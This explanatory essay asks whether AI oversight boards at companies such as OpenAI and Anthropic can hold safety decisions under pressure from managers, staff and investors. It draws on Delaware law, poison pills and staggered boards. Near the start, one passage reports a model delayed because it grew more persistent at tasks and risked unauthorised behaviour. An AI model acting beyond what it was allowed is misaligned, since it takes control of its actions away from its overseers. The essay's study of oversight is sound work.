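# Can AI oversight boards hold safety decisions under pressure? Evidence from takeover defences and board entrenchment

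## What an oversight board must withstand

AI oversight bodies are boards, committees, trusts and outside panels with some power over an AI company's safety decisions. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, both have them. McDonnell and Rozenshtein (2024), in *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance*, trace the unusual structures of both companies to the same worry that a developer seeking only profit will make unsafe choices when they are more profitable. An oversight body should be able to stop such a choice, even when managers, staff or investors want to go ahead. Its ability to do so depends largely on ordinary corporate law and on who can leave without losing much.

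### What a delay costs

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI said it was holding back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised security concerns. The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against the risk of unauthorised behaviour. The company's head of safety systems said the version "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

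If a rival releases a comparable model during the wait, customers choosing a supplier that month will tend to choose the rival. Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, told TIME in 2024 that more time in the market with the best model brings a clear economic advantage, while more testing time brings more confidence that a launch is safe. The sums have grown a lot since then. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, or about $1.3 billion a week, and its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. Anthropic would lose only part of its revenue during a six-week delay, because the older models would keep selling, but it would presumably still owe much of the computing bill.

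Shareholders, including employees who hold shares, bear part of the loss from a delay. Executives lose standing with investors and with the team that built the model. Most of the people the delay protects are outside the company and have no vote in it. If the delay works, they may never learn that they were at risk.

The loss is not certain, though. On November 30, 2026, eleven days after its shares began trading, Anthropic announced a delay of at least six weeks, and the shares rose about 7% when the market opened, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). Accounts differ on what the company delayed. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) described a hold on a model's public release and on its use by employees. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*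 (Ortutay, 2026) described a later start to training, which costs less in the short run because no finished product is held back.

One morning's share price is weak evidence, and rumours of a codebreaking breakthrough at Anthropic had circulated all weekend. The bigger problem is that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced this delay himself, as company policy. An oversight body matters most when the chief executive has decided to release. Delaying the release would then involve an open dispute at the top of the company, and investors might react very differently to that.

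### How control of a company works

Most large American companies, including Anthropic, are incorporated in Delaware. Under Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers*, a board of directors manages the company or directs those who do. Shareholders elect the directors, and the holders of a majority of the voting shares can normally remove a director with or without a reason. The board usually appoints and dismisses the chief executive. Shareholders who dislike a decision therefore replace the directors rather than give the chief executive orders. The new directors can then change the decision or replace the chief executive.

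A company's charter, its founding legal document, can alter most of these links. It can create a staggered board, with directors split into as many as three classes whose terms end in different years. Shareholders can then remove a director only for cause, meaning misconduct or incapacity rather than disagreement, unless the charter provides otherwise. The charter can also let one class of stock elect particular directors, or give one director more votes than another.

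Directors of a Delaware corporation cannot remove each other. Mondaq's *Removal of Directors of a Delaware Corporation* cites a 2010 case in which the Delaware Court of Chancery, the state's business court, struck down a bylaw that would have shrunk a board. A majority can outvote a colleague it finds troublesome, but must wait for shareholders to remove that person.

Directors also owe fiduciary duties, legal obligations of care and loyalty to the company and its shareholders. Courts give directors wide leeway in business decisions, so even a conventional board can hold back a risky model if it has sensible reasons. They have less leeway when selling control of the company. Since the *Revlon* case of 1986, directors of an ordinary Delaware corporation must then seek the best value reasonably available for shareholders.

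### What a public benefit corporation changes

A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance three things: shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company's conduct materially affects, and a public purpose stated in its charter. Anthropic is one, and OpenAI turned its commercial arm into one in October 2025.

The public benefit corporation form legally protects directors. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, a director's balancing decision satisfies their duties if it is informed and disinterested, unless no person of ordinary, sound judgement would approve it. *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*, by Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco, describes the court's first ruling on these duties, issued on July 29, 2026. A private company short of capital had taken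 money from two existing investors, on terms that would raise their stake from about 25% to nearly 85%. Other shareholders sued the directors who had negotiated the deal. The court dismissed the claims and held that directors of public benefit corporations cannot aim simply at the best price for shareholders, even in a sale of control.

So a board under pressure can no longer claim that the law compels it to take the highest bid. But directors who release a model whose safety is in doubt, after an informed discussion, get the same legal protection as directors who hold it back. In the 2026 case, that protection covered directors who had agreed to hand investors control.

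The form gives outsiders very little. Directors owe no duty to the people whom the company affects, and only shareholders can sue over how directors balance competing interests. Those who sue must together own 2% of the shares or, at a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) gives an offering price of $83 for Anthropic, at which $2 million buys about 24,100 shares. A wealthy critic could afford that, but would still have to sue as a shareholder. The company must report to shareholders on its public benefit at least every two years, against standards that its own board sets.

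Israel called the status "a flexibility, not a mandate" in the TIME interview. McDonnell and Rozenshtein are harsher, arguing that a company can use its public purpose as a pretext while it pursues profit. The more basic gap for an oversight body is that the status doesn't change how directors are elected, so shareholders who want a different balance between profit and public purpose can still vote for directors who will pursue it.

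### Four kinds of oversight body

All oversight bodies can give advice, but they differ in whether they can also delay a decision, forbid it, or replace the people who make it.

| Body | Delay or veto a release | Replace people |
|---|---|---|
| Full board | Yes, by majority vote | Can dismiss the chief executive, but not fellow directors |
| Board committee | Only with a grant of that power | Only with a grant of that power |
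| Outside trust | Usually not directly | Can elect and remove directors if its shares carry that right |
| Advisory panel | No | No |

The full board has the most formal power, but when OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, he was back within a week. A committee has only the power the board delegates to it, which can be nearly all of the board's own, and the board can generally take that power back. The power of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is harder to withdraw. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that a memorandum between OpenAI and California's attorney general lets the committee halt a release even when the model meets the company's safety thresholds. OpenAI's directors would presumably have to answer to the state before they withdrew that power.

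An outside trust influences safety decisions indirectly, through the directors it elects. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect and remove a majority of the directors but has no vote on general shareholder matters. If the chief executive wants to release a model next week, the trust's remedy is to find directors who would object, and even they might not be consulted in time. Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI law programme at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit mandate that such decisions go to Anthropic's board.

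Advisory panels depend on the decision-maker's willingness to listen. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses each model's risks and recommends safeguards, but the chief executive or a delegate decides. Members of an outside panel can at least resign in public. Axon, which makes Tasers, effectively lost an ethics board this way in 2022, when nine of the eleven members resigned after the company announced plans for Taser-carrying drones in schools without consulting them.

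A delay is often easier to defend than a veto because it isn't a final refusal. A standing rule can also make the delay automatic, so nobody has to win a vote during a crisis. Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to help build the next one, and Nolan reports that Amodei wants a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days written into regulation. The weakness of such a rule is that whoever has the authority to rewrite it can shorten or remove the wait.

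### Where the pressure comes from

Managers put pressure on an oversight body through the information they give it and their influence over who sits on it. Outside directors usually work part-time and learn about a model mostly from people who report to the chief executive. The Delaware Code fully protects directors who rely in good faith on what the company's officers tell them. This is reasonable because no director can rerun every test, but it also means that a director who accepts an overly optimistic safety report runs little legal risk. Managers often help choose their overseers as well. Anthropic's executives, for example, picked the first five members of its trust. A body whose members were chosen by management may gradually come to serve the managers whose decisions it should check, without any visible conflict.

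Staff can put pressure on a board by threatening to leave. AI companies depend on researchers whom competitors would gladly hire, and McDonnell and Rozenshtein point out that a for-profit rival can offer them more money or the chance to build bigger systems sooner. If enough researchers threaten to go, the company may collapse if the board holds to its decision.

The threat of resignation can also push a company towards caution. Nolan reports that several prominent safety researchers broke with Anthropic in the months before its share listing, and that one former employee who had resigned over safety spoke at a protest outside its headquarters. But such a resignation also removes someone from the company who might have backed a cautious board in the next dispute.

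Investors can vote for other directors, or buy enough shares to control the vote. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), the Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis argues that Twitter's directors would have breached their duties to shareholders if they had refused Elon Musk's offer, even if they had thought him the wrong owner for a public forum. His reason is that the offer was so far above their advisers' valuation. A public benefit charter is meant to keep directors from being forced to accept such an offer.

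Investors can also withhold money. Daniel Colson of the AI Policy Institute, a research group, suggested to TIME that when Anthropic's funds ran out, its board might have to accept a big technology company's terms to get capital. Anthropic is far from running out now. Mowshowitz counted $131 billion on hand in October 2026, before the share listing raised more. Yet that covers only about a sixth of the company's computing commitments, and customers or investors must supply the rest. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) also raised the possibility that some investors would discount the stock because of the company's public benefit status.

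A defence against one of these pressures may do nothing about the others. Staggered terms slow an attempt to vote out the board, but they can't keep an engineer from resigning or make a safety report more candid.

### Two ways to fail

An oversight body can allow the release of a dangerous model by giving way when it is right. Holding firm when it is wrong can delay or block a useful model, and may let a less careful developer take the lead. McDonnell and Rozenshtein take both dangers seriously, and warn that nonprofit control could make a developer too cautious and that a board that chooses its own successors is hard to correct if it is incompetent, self-dealing or mistaken about its mission.

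Insulation means rules that make a body's members hard to remove, outvote or defund. It becomes entrenchment when those rules protect members who are using their power badly. For a rough calculation of when insulation is worthwhile, take the cases in which a body orders a halt that it would abandon under pressure without insulation. Let *p* be the share of those halts that are justified, *H* the harm that a justified halt averts, and *C* the loss from a needless one. Insulation is worthwhile on average in these cases when *pH* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, that is, when *p* is greater than *C*/(*H* + *C*). If *H* is ten times *C*, the body needs to be right only about one time in eleven.

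For catastrophic risks, this calculation makes the case for insulation look stronger than it is. It treats *p* as fixed, but directors whom nobody can remove may become careless or stop listening. It also counts only decisions to halt, although insulation equally protects a captured board that approves everything, since nobody can replace the directors who should have objected.

There is some evidence that insulation need not ruin a board's judgement. McDonnell and Rozenshtein review research on companies controlled by foundations, which are common in Denmark and whose boards answer to no outside shareholder majority. The findings are mixed but fairly positive. These companies generally perform about as well as ordinary ones, often with somewhat less risk. However, they were not deciding whether to release a frontier AI model.

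AI oversight bodies are too few and too new to show whether they can hold safety decisions under pressure, so researchers turn to takeover defences, the rules that companies use to fend off unwelcome buyers. Companies have been adopting and dropping these defences for decades, which lets economists compare boards that shareholders could easily remove with boards that they could not. The for-cause rule in the Delaware Code also protects a director who refuses a model release in the same way as one who refuses a takeover bid. The comparison is limited mainly because the takeover studies mostly track share values and business decisions. They can show whether a protected board keeps its seats and what it does with the company's money, but not whether it would judge a dangerous model correctly.

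## Poison pills: stopping a buyer of control

An investor who dislikes a cautious board can try to buy enough shares to replace it. The usual defence is a poison pill, which lets all other shareholders buy new stock at a discount once one holder passes a set stake, shrinking that holder's share of the company. In *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, Hart and Zingales (2017) explain why a company that gives up profit for a social aim might need such a defence. They argue that it is open to "amoral drift", in which a buyer takes it over and makes it put profit first, even if most of its shareholders support the aim.

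### Why shareholders sell anyway

Suppose an AI company has 100 million shares. Each share is worth $10 if the company holds back a model for more testing and $15 if it releases the model now, but releasing it now does harm to outsiders equal to $6 a share. The delay is better overall, because the release is worth only $9 a share after subtracting that harm. The proportions come from Hart and Zingales's example about pollution.

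In Hart and Zingales's model, shareholders give some weight to harm done to others, but only when they feel responsible for it. Suppose most of them count such harm at 90% of its full value. In a vote, each acts as if their own vote will be decisive, since that is the only case in which it matters. Each therefore compares $10 with the delay to $15 without it, minus $5.40 for the harm (90% of $6). That leaves $9.60, so they choose the delay.

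Now a bidder that cares only about money offers $12 for every share. It says that once it owns more than half of them, it will force the remaining holders to sell at $11.

| One shareholder's choice | If the bid fails | If the bid succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Sell | $12 | $12 |
| Keep the share | $10 | $11 |

Selling pays better in both cases. The harm is as large as before, but a small shareholder's sale almost certainly won't decide the outcome, so the shareholder hardly feels responsible for it. Everyone reasons this way, so the bid succeeds. The bidder then releases the model and makes at least $3 a share, or $300 million. A board that expects this has a reason to release the model itself.

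Takeovers put less pressure on careless companies to become careful than on careful companies to become careless. A rich person who wanted to make a careless company careful would have to pay $15 a share for stock that would then be worth $10 a share, losing $500 million.

The argument depends on how shareholders think about responsibility. ProMarket, summarising the paper, points out that the drift occurs if they judge an act by its consequences. Shareholders who followed Kant, and did only what they would want every shareholder to do, would presumably refuse to sell. Hart and Zingales also concede that the takeover market in their example no longer exists in the United States. Delaware's courts have made it hard to force out the remaining holders at a price well below the offer, and pills in effect make a bidder first win a vote, in which shareholders feel responsible again.

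So a pill protects a social aim only if enough shareholders care about it. In this model, a shareholder votes for caution when the weight they put on harm exceeds the profit given up divided by the harm avoided. In this example, the threshold is $5 divided by $6, or about 83%, which is high. If the harm were $50 a share, a weight of just over 10% would be enough. Even fairly selfish shareholders might vote against a catastrophic risk if they believed the estimate of harm. They might still vote for release if they thought a rival would do the same damage anyway, a case that Hart and Zingales raise but do not resolve.

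### How a pill works

The board gives shareholders one right for each share they own, without needing their approval. The rights are worth almost nothing at first, but they take effect when someone acquires more than a set percentage of the company, usually 15% to 20%. Every shareholder except the acquirer may then buy new shares at a steep discount. Until someone crosses that threshold, the board can cancel the rights for a token payment, which lawyers call redeeming the pill. A bidder therefore has to either persuade the board to cancel the rights or replace the board.

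The company in the earlier example has 100 million shares at $10 each. If a bidder reaches 15%, it triggers the pill. The bidder's 15 million shares are worth $150 million. For each share they own, holders of the other 85 million shares may buy two new ones for $10 in total, which is half price. If they all do so, the company issues 170 million shares and takes in $850 million.

There are now 270 million shares, and the bidder's 15 million are about 5.6% of them. The company was worth $1 billion and now has $850 million more in cash, so each share is worth about $6.85. The bidder's stake has fallen in value to about $103 million.

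The other shareholders gain the $47 million that the bidder loses, after subtracting what they paid for their new shares. They also have a strong reason to take part, because anyone who doesn't is left with shares that have fallen from $10 to $6.85. Buying more before the pill takes effect doesn't help the bidder. On the same terms, a bidder who went straight to 60% would end up with a third of the shares and lose about $133 million.

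Boards rarely expect to carry out this threat. They make it to keep a buyer's stake below the trigger, and it works only if the buyer believes the board would let the rights take effect.

### What Delaware's courts allow

In August 1984 the board of Household International, a financial services company, adopted a pill by fourteen votes to two, with no hostile bid under way. One of the two opponents, John Moran, chaired Household's largest shareholder. He sued, but the Delaware Supreme Court upheld the pill in *Moran v. Household Intern., Inc* (1985). This older type of pill worked only after a merger, when each right would let its holder buy $200 of the acquirer's stock for $100. Later pills also let holders buy the target's own shares at a discount.

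Moran and the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal markets regulator, argued that the board was taking away shareholders' right to receive hostile offers. The court answered that a bidder still had several ways to proceed, such as making an offer on condition that the board redeemed the rights, or staying just under 20% and asking other shareholders to help remove the directors. The court also held that Household's directors could not arbitrarily refuse to redeem the pill when a real offer came, and that judges would review that decision separately.

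The standard for that review came from a case earlier in 1985. Unocal, an oil company, was fighting off its biggest shareholder, T. Boone Pickens. It offered to buy back 50 million of its shares at $72 each, 57% above the market price, but refused to buy any from Pickens, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Delaware High Court Hands Unocal Major Victory in Mesa Fight*. The court allowed this and set a two-part test. Directors must show that, after a proper investigation, they had reasonable grounds to see a danger to the company's policy and effectiveness, and that their response was reasonable in relation to that danger. This is stricter than the usual deference to business decisions because the directors have to make their case first.

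A board can't use a pill to restrict its successors' powers. In *Quickturn Design Systems, Inc. v. Mentor Graphics Corporation* (1998), the Delaware Supreme Court struck down a term that would have stopped newly elected directors from redeeming a pill for six months. Such a limit has to be in the charter. A buyer can therefore still get past any pill by replacing the board, though staggered terms slow this down, as they did in the Airgas case of 2011.

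Boards later turned pills against activists, investors who buy a modest stake and press for changes. In March 2020, after shares in the American pipeline company Williams had fallen about 55% since January, its board adopted a one-year pill with a 5% trigger. The board knew of no activist buying the stock. McCormick (2021), in *The Williams Companies Stockholder Litigation*, ruled the pill invalid and permanently blocked it.

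The directors gave three reasons for the pill: to guard against activism in general, to stop activists from chasing short-term gains or distracting managers, and to prevent anyone from building up a stake before having to disclose it. McCormick, then a judge on Delaware's Court of Chancery, rejected the first two as hypothetical. Under Delaware law, directors cannot defend a measure by saying that shareholders would otherwise vote mistakenly. She assumed that the third was legitimate, but found the pill out of proportion to it.

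The 5% trigger was unusually low; only 2% of pills had a trigger below 10%. But McCormick objected most to a clause that could count shareholders as one holder if they acted "in parallel" towards a common goal. Attending the same meetings or exchanging information could count as evidence of this. Two holders with 3% each could have triggered the pill if they had discussed an environmental proposal and then pressed the board to adopt it. At an AI company, the same clause could deter shareholders who wanted *more* caution from talking to one another.

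The ruling is a problem for anyone who wants to use a pill to protect safety decisions. Much of the case for insulating an oversight body is that shareholders will give too little weight to harm to others, which is close to saying they will vote wrongly. Directors of a public benefit corporation might do better by arguing that a particular buyer threatens the purpose in the charter, but they would need evidence about that buyer, and the outcome is hard to predict.

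### Do pills stop takeovers or lower a company's value?

Comment and Schwert's *Poison or Placebo?* (1995) studied takeovers of American companies during the years when pills were spreading. By the time of the study, a pill or a state anti-takeover law covered 87% of exchange-listed companies. These defences had not systematically deterred takeovers, but shareholders of companies with pills received higher premiums over the earlier market price. On this evidence, a pill mainly gives the board bargaining power. That helps shareholders but is much less useful to an oversight body, because a buyer who pays more still gets control.

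The effect on a company's value is harder to measure, because boards don't adopt pills at random. *The Insignificance of Clear-Day Poison Pills* (Catan, 2019) followed almost 2,200 companies from 1996 to 2014. A clear-day pill is one that a board adopts with no bid in sight. Catan measured value by Tobin's Q, a company's market value divided by the replacement cost of its assets. Companies with pills had lower values, and a company's own value was lower when it had a pill than when it didn't.

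The timing suggests that pills did not cause the fall in value. All of the fall came before the board adopted the pill, and it followed a decline in the company's operating performance. Dropping a pill made no difference to value, whereas one would expect some recovery if pills were destroying it. Catan concludes that the correlation between pills and lower value is spurious, because companies in trouble lose value and then adopt pills.

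A second problem is that every company has a pill available. Many boards keep the documents "on the shelf" (CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Redemption Mechanisms in Poison Pills*, 2023), partly because firms that advise shareholders on voting oppose directors who adopt a pill for more than a year without a shareholder vote. Williams's bankers counted 946 active pills at the end of 2009 and only 55 at the end of 2019. Most of the companies that dropped theirs could have brought one back within days, so comparing companies with and without a pill is weak evidence of what would happen if pills did not exist.

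Researchers call this standing option a "shadow pill". *Shadow Pills and Long-Term Firm Value* estimates its effect using laws that 35 American states passed between 1986 and 2009 to confirm that boards could use pills. Because the states passed these laws at different times, companies that had just gained a firmer right to a pill could be compared with companies elsewhere that had not. Firm value rose where the right became firmer, though the states may also have differed in other ways that explain some of the rise. The increase was larger at companies that innovated more or depended more on long-term relationships with staff, customers and suppliers, and AI developers seem to fit that description well.

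Many companies adopted poison pills in response to the 2020 market crash. *Crisis Poison Pills* (Eldar and Wittry, 2021) found that share prices rose when companies announced them. The gains came from companies in which activists had bought stakes and from industries that the pandemic hit hard. Investors also reacted well to terms designed to stall activists, the sort of terms that led a court to strike down the Williams pill. One possible explanation is that a board needs time when its company's share price has fallen for reasons that have little to do with management. An AI company's board might be in a similar position if a safety delay pushed down its share price.

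This evidence is limited, however. According to McCormick's ruling, companies adopted 21 pills between March 13 and April 6, 2020, and 13 of those companies already faced activist campaigns. *Blood in the Water* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2022) reports mixed findings for the pandemic, with some studies showing lower returns at companies with more takeover defences. A price rise on the day may also mean only that investors took the pill as a sign of an imminent bid.

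Taken together, the studies give little reason to think that an ordinary pill will ruin a company, and even less that it will keep out a determined, wealthy buyer.

### A pill for an oversight body

An ordinary pill protects whoever controls the board. An oversight body would need one that automatically triggers a costly consequence when someone removes its members or releases a model without its review. Nobody seems to have published a design for this, so any version must be inferred from how takeover pills work. After OpenAI's 2023 crisis, Harvard professor Roberto Tallarita wrote that no corporate planner had yet found a watertight answer to amoral drift, according to Board Agenda.

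Forced disclosure would be the simplest consequence. The charter could require the company to publish the body's latest safety opinion within, say, two days of any member's removal, leaving out only dangerous technical details. Managers who removed a member to bury a warning would then make that warning public, while managers with good reasons for the removal would lose little. Disclosure also does limited damage when the body is wrong, because outsiders can read its opinion and see that it is weak.

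A shift of votes would be stronger. Suppose investors hold 100 million votes, and removing the body gives a special class of shares 40 million votes for a year. The investors would then need more than 70 million votes, rather than 50 million, to win the next contested decision. This amounts to a 70% override threshold that applies only after somebody has removed the body. It would protect a bad body as firmly as a good one. An independent person would also have to cast the 40 million votes, since the members who might have done so would be gone.

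Either version would need a trigger that nobody could dispute. Removal is easy to define because it leaves a record, but "bypassing" the body is much harder to define, since a company might release a model under an old approval or call it an update rather than a new model. A broad definition would cover these cases, but it could also make staff afraid to discuss routine changes, much as the Williams clause could have made shareholders afraid to talk to each other.

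The penalty also has to fall on the person it is meant to deter. When a bidder triggers a poison pill, the bidder loses money and the other shareholders gain it, so those shareholders have good reason to use their rights. A chief executive who dismisses an oversight body may lose nothing personally if the penalty falls on the company. The penalty could also hurt customers and staff, who would then press the body to give way before it took effect.

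Finally, somebody other than managers must be able to cancel the device. It would be worthless if managers could cancel it, but if nobody could, a mistaken oversight body might be impossible to correct. Anthropic's arrangement works in the opposite direction to a pill. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) describes a "kill switch" that lets a supermajority of investors remove the company's "mission guardians", the paper's term for self-appointed overseers who can put a mission above investors' wishes.

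### What a pill cannot stop

A pill limits how many shares one holder can own, but it doesn't limit how many votes that holder can win from other shareholders in a proxy fight, which is a contest to replace directors. In the *Moran* case, witnesses described investors with less than 10% of a company who had gained control through a proxy fight or the threat of one.

Williams had experienced something similar before it adopted its pill. In late 2011 two funds each bought slightly less than 5% of the company, and in 2014 their leaders joined the board. They pushed for a merger, which failed, and then tried with four other directors to replace the chief executive. When that failed too, all six resigned. One of the fund leaders threatened a proxy fight to replace the whole board, and backed down only after Williams named three new directors. Neither fund needed a large enough stake to trigger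 an ordinary pill.

A pill doesn't bind the directors who control it, either. They can redeem it if they want to sell the company, and it has no bearing on whether they release a doubtful model.

A poison pill also doesn't help against staff who threaten to quit, as OpenAI's did in 2023, because they aren't trying to buy the company. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, argues that OpenAI and Anthropic weakened ordinary shareholders but left their missions open to pressure from employees and suppliers with a stake in future profits.

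A manager can withhold information from the board without owning any shares. Most of the Williams directors admitted that they had not read the key terms of their own pill before the lawsuit. They had relied on presentations from managers and advisers, and McCormick still found their investigation reasonable. A chief executive who left a bad test result out of a similar presentation would not trigger a pill.

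## Staggered boards: slowing the removal of directors

An investor who can't buy control because of a poison pill can still try to vote out the board. A staggered board slows this down because only one class of directors, usually a third of them, stands for election each year.

Staggered boards and poison pills are each weak without the other. In *The Powerful Antitakeover Force of Staggered Boards*, Bebchuk, Coates and Subramanian (2002) explain that before pills existed, a bidder could buy most of the shares. Directors with staggered terms could stay for a while, but they were certain to lose the next election and had little reason not to resign. A pill blocks the purchase, so directors who lose one election can stay and hope to win the next.

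A poison pill can fail within days if directors' terms aren't staggered. In June 1995 IBM offered $60 a share for the software company Lotus, about twice the market price. Lotus had a pill, but its shareholders could replace all six directors at any time by signing written consents. Less than a week later, Lotus agreed to sell for $64 a share.

### Counting the elections

The number of elections a challenger must win to control the board is the number of seats needed for a majority divided by the number of seats up each year, rounded up. On a board of nine in three classes, a majority is five seats and three come up each year, so the challenger must win two elections. If all nine seats came up every year, one would be enough.

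A larger board doesn't change the number of elections needed to win a majority. On a board of fifteen with three classes, five seats are up each year, so winning the eight needed for a majority still takes two elections. Adding a fourth class, which New York allows, does increase the number. On a board of twelve, three seats would then be up each year, and winning a majority of seven would take three elections.

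The wait depends on when the challenger arrives. A challenger who arrives just before an annual meeting can win three seats almost at once and three more a year later. One who arrives just after a meeting waits a year for the first election and another year for the second. With three classes, the delay is between one and two years, or a year and a half on average if challengers arrive at random times.

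Electing the whole board once every three years, which American states don't allow, would produce the same average delay as a staggered board, but challengers who arrived just before an election would hardly have to wait. Bebchuk and colleagues think the staggered board's guaranteed minimum delay of a year matters more than the average, because a company that needs a particular business now will usually look elsewhere rather than wait.

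Having to win two elections also creates a pricing problem for the bidder. Shareholders rarely vote for a bidder's candidates without a firm offer, so the bidder has to name a price before the first election and keep it open until the second. Suppose a company is worth $100 a share today and will be worth either $130 or $70 in a year, with equal probability. The bidder could run the company well enough to make it worth 20% more, and offers $110.

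If the value rises to $130, shareholders reject the $110 offer. If it falls to $70, they accept, and the bidder pays $110 for shares worth only $84 to it. The offer therefore succeeds only when the bidder overpays. With a single election a year from now, the bidder could wait and set its price then.

An investor who wants to overturn a safety decision, rather than buy the company, wouldn't have to offer a price for its shares. They would still have to keep a coalition of shareholders together for a year, over a dispute that might look quite different by the second vote.

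### Ways around the delay

Staggered terms don't protect a board if shareholders have a quicker way to change its majority. Shareholders who can remove directors without cause can vote out the whole board between annual meetings, if they can also call a special meeting or act by written consent. If shareholders can add seats and fill them, they can do what lawyers call packing the board. For example, they can enlarge a board of nine to nineteen and elect ten new directors, who then outvote the original nine.

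Bebchuk and colleagues call a staggered board "effective" only if the charter creates it and shareholders cannot pack the board or remove directors without cause. The charter matters because changing it requires approval from both the board and the shareholders, whereas shareholders can usually change the bylaws, a company's internal rules, on their own.

A supermajority rule can keep shareholders from packing a board when the charter does not. At Circon, a maker of medical devices, the bylaws let the board set the number of directors, and shareholders could in theory have changed that rule and added directors of their own. But changing a bylaw took two-thirds of all the shares, and insiders held about a quarter, so a challenger would have needed 89% of the rest.

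U.S. Surgical tried to buy Circon in August 1996, offering almost 70% more than the market price. It won two board seats in October 1997 but never reached the second election, because it sold itself to Tyco, which had a policy against hostile acquisitions. Circon later sold itself to a different buyer for 17% less than U.S. Surgical's first offer.

Circon's directors had kept their majority, but the long fight hurt the business. The chief executive, Richard Auhll, recalled that the company spent heavily on incentives for its sales staff and still couldn't keep them.

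### What happened to hostile bids

Bebchuk and colleagues collected all 92 hostile bids for American companies that began and ended between 1996 and 2000. The outcomes after nine months differed sharply.

| Outcome after nine months | Effective staggered board (45 bids) | Other boards (47 bids) |
|---|---|---|
| Stayed independent | 27 (60%) | 16 (34%) |
| Sold to another buyer | 11 (24%) | 16 (34%) |
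| Sold to the first bidder | 7 (16%) | 15 (32%) |

The gap remained after controlling for deal size, the premium offered and the target's other defences. No bidder won two elections against an effective staggered board, and only the contest at Circon reached a first vote. Boards with this protection sometimes sold the company, but they nearly always could have refused. In two cases where a bidder had started a proxy fight and later succeeded, the directors were already under a legal duty to get the best price.

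Shareholders whose companies stayed independent ended up worse off than if they had accepted the bid, and effective staggered boards did not bring in enough extra money from successful bidders to make up for this. Bebchuk and colleagues put the overall loss to shareholders at 8% to 10%, a figure that applies only to companies that received a hostile bid.

Gordon, in *Takeover defenses work. is that such a bad thing?*, wondered whether anyone should be shocked that takeover defences work. For an oversight body, the useful part of the finding is that they do. The finding rests on only 92 bids, though, and companies with effective staggered boards may have differed from the others in ways the controls missed. All the bidders were trying to buy a company rather than reverse a single decision, which might take fewer new directors.

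### Air Products and Airgas

In October 2009 Air Products, a large industrial gas company, privately offered $60 a share for Airgas, which mostly sold gas in cylinders. The fight that followed became the leading test of a poison pill combined with a staggered board. William Chandler, who headed Delaware's Court of Chancery, recounted the fight in his ruling, *Air Products and Chemicals, Inc. v. Airgas, Inc.* (2011).

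Airgas's board refused the first offer and another of $62 a share that December. In February 2010 Air Products offered $60 a share in cash directly to shareholders. Airgas had a poison pill with a 15% trigger. Its nine directors were split into three classes, so Air Products needed five seats for a majority but could win only three that year.

Air Products nominated three independent candidates and proposed a bylaw that would move Airgas's annual meeting to January. The second election would then come about four months after the first. In April, Airgas's directors had given themselves the power to set the date of the 2010 meeting, which the old rules would have required by August. They chose September 15. One director testified that they wanted more time to inform shareholders and show better results.

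Shareholders elected all three candidates and approved the January bylaw. Airgas's founder and chief executive, Peter McCausland, was among the directors who lost their seats. Eight days later, the board added a tenth seat and appointed him to it. Another Air Products bylaw that shareholders had just approved limited the board's power to bring back defeated directors, but exempted the chief executive.

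The two companies then went to court over the meeting date. Holders of 45.8% of the shares entitled to vote had backed the January bylaw, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn (2010). That was a majority of the votes cast, and Chandler's court upheld the bylaw on October 8. The Delaware Supreme Court reversed the decision on November 23. The judges held that the bylaw in effect removed directors before their three years were up, without the supermajority vote that the charter required (Brady, 2010, *Delaware Supreme Court Rules in Favor of Airgas on Annual Meeting Bylaw*). The law firm Bayard (2010) notes that they did not insist on terms of exactly three years. But the January meeting would have cut about eight months from the terms of the next class.

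Meanwhile, Air Products' own candidates were turning against its bid. They had promised to consider it without bias. On the board, they questioned managers about the company's five-year plan and pressed the other directors to hire a third investment bank. Air Products had raised its offer to $63.50 a share and then $65.50, and in December it made a "best and final" offer of $70. All three banks called that inadequate. The ten directors rejected it unanimously, saying Airgas was worth at least $78 in a sale. One of the new directors, John Clancey, told the others, "We have to protect the pill."

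Chandler reluctantly upheld the pill on February 15, 2011. He wrote that shareholders already had the information they needed and that he personally saw no threat. But he had to follow earlier Delaware Supreme Court decisions, under which a low price counts as a threat when shareholders might accept it by mistake, and there was some evidence that they would. In December, short-term investors owned about 46% of Airgas. Many had bought below $70 and would have happily sold at that price, whatever the company might be worth later.

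Chandler also had to decide whether Airgas's defences made it realistically impossible to win control. Airgas's charter let holders of 67% of all shares remove the whole board without cause, so, as he pointed out, Airgas did not have an "effective" staggered board in the sense that Bebchuk and colleagues use. In practice, the vote looked very hard to win. Directors and officers held 11% of the shares, and about 12% had not voted in September. Air Products held 2% and would have needed more than 85% of the rest. Neither side's expert could name a contest in which a challenger had won that much support.

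Air Products could instead wait for the next annual meeting, due around September 2011, and win a simple majority of the votes cast. Chandler thought this was realistic. He knew of no bidder that had won two such elections, but the Supreme Court had ruled in 2010 that a pill and a staggered board together only delay a bidder. Air Products had already said it wouldn't wait another eight months. It dropped its $5.9 billion bid shortly after Chandler's ruling, according to Davis Polk's *Delaware Court Declines to Pull Airgas Poison Pill*.

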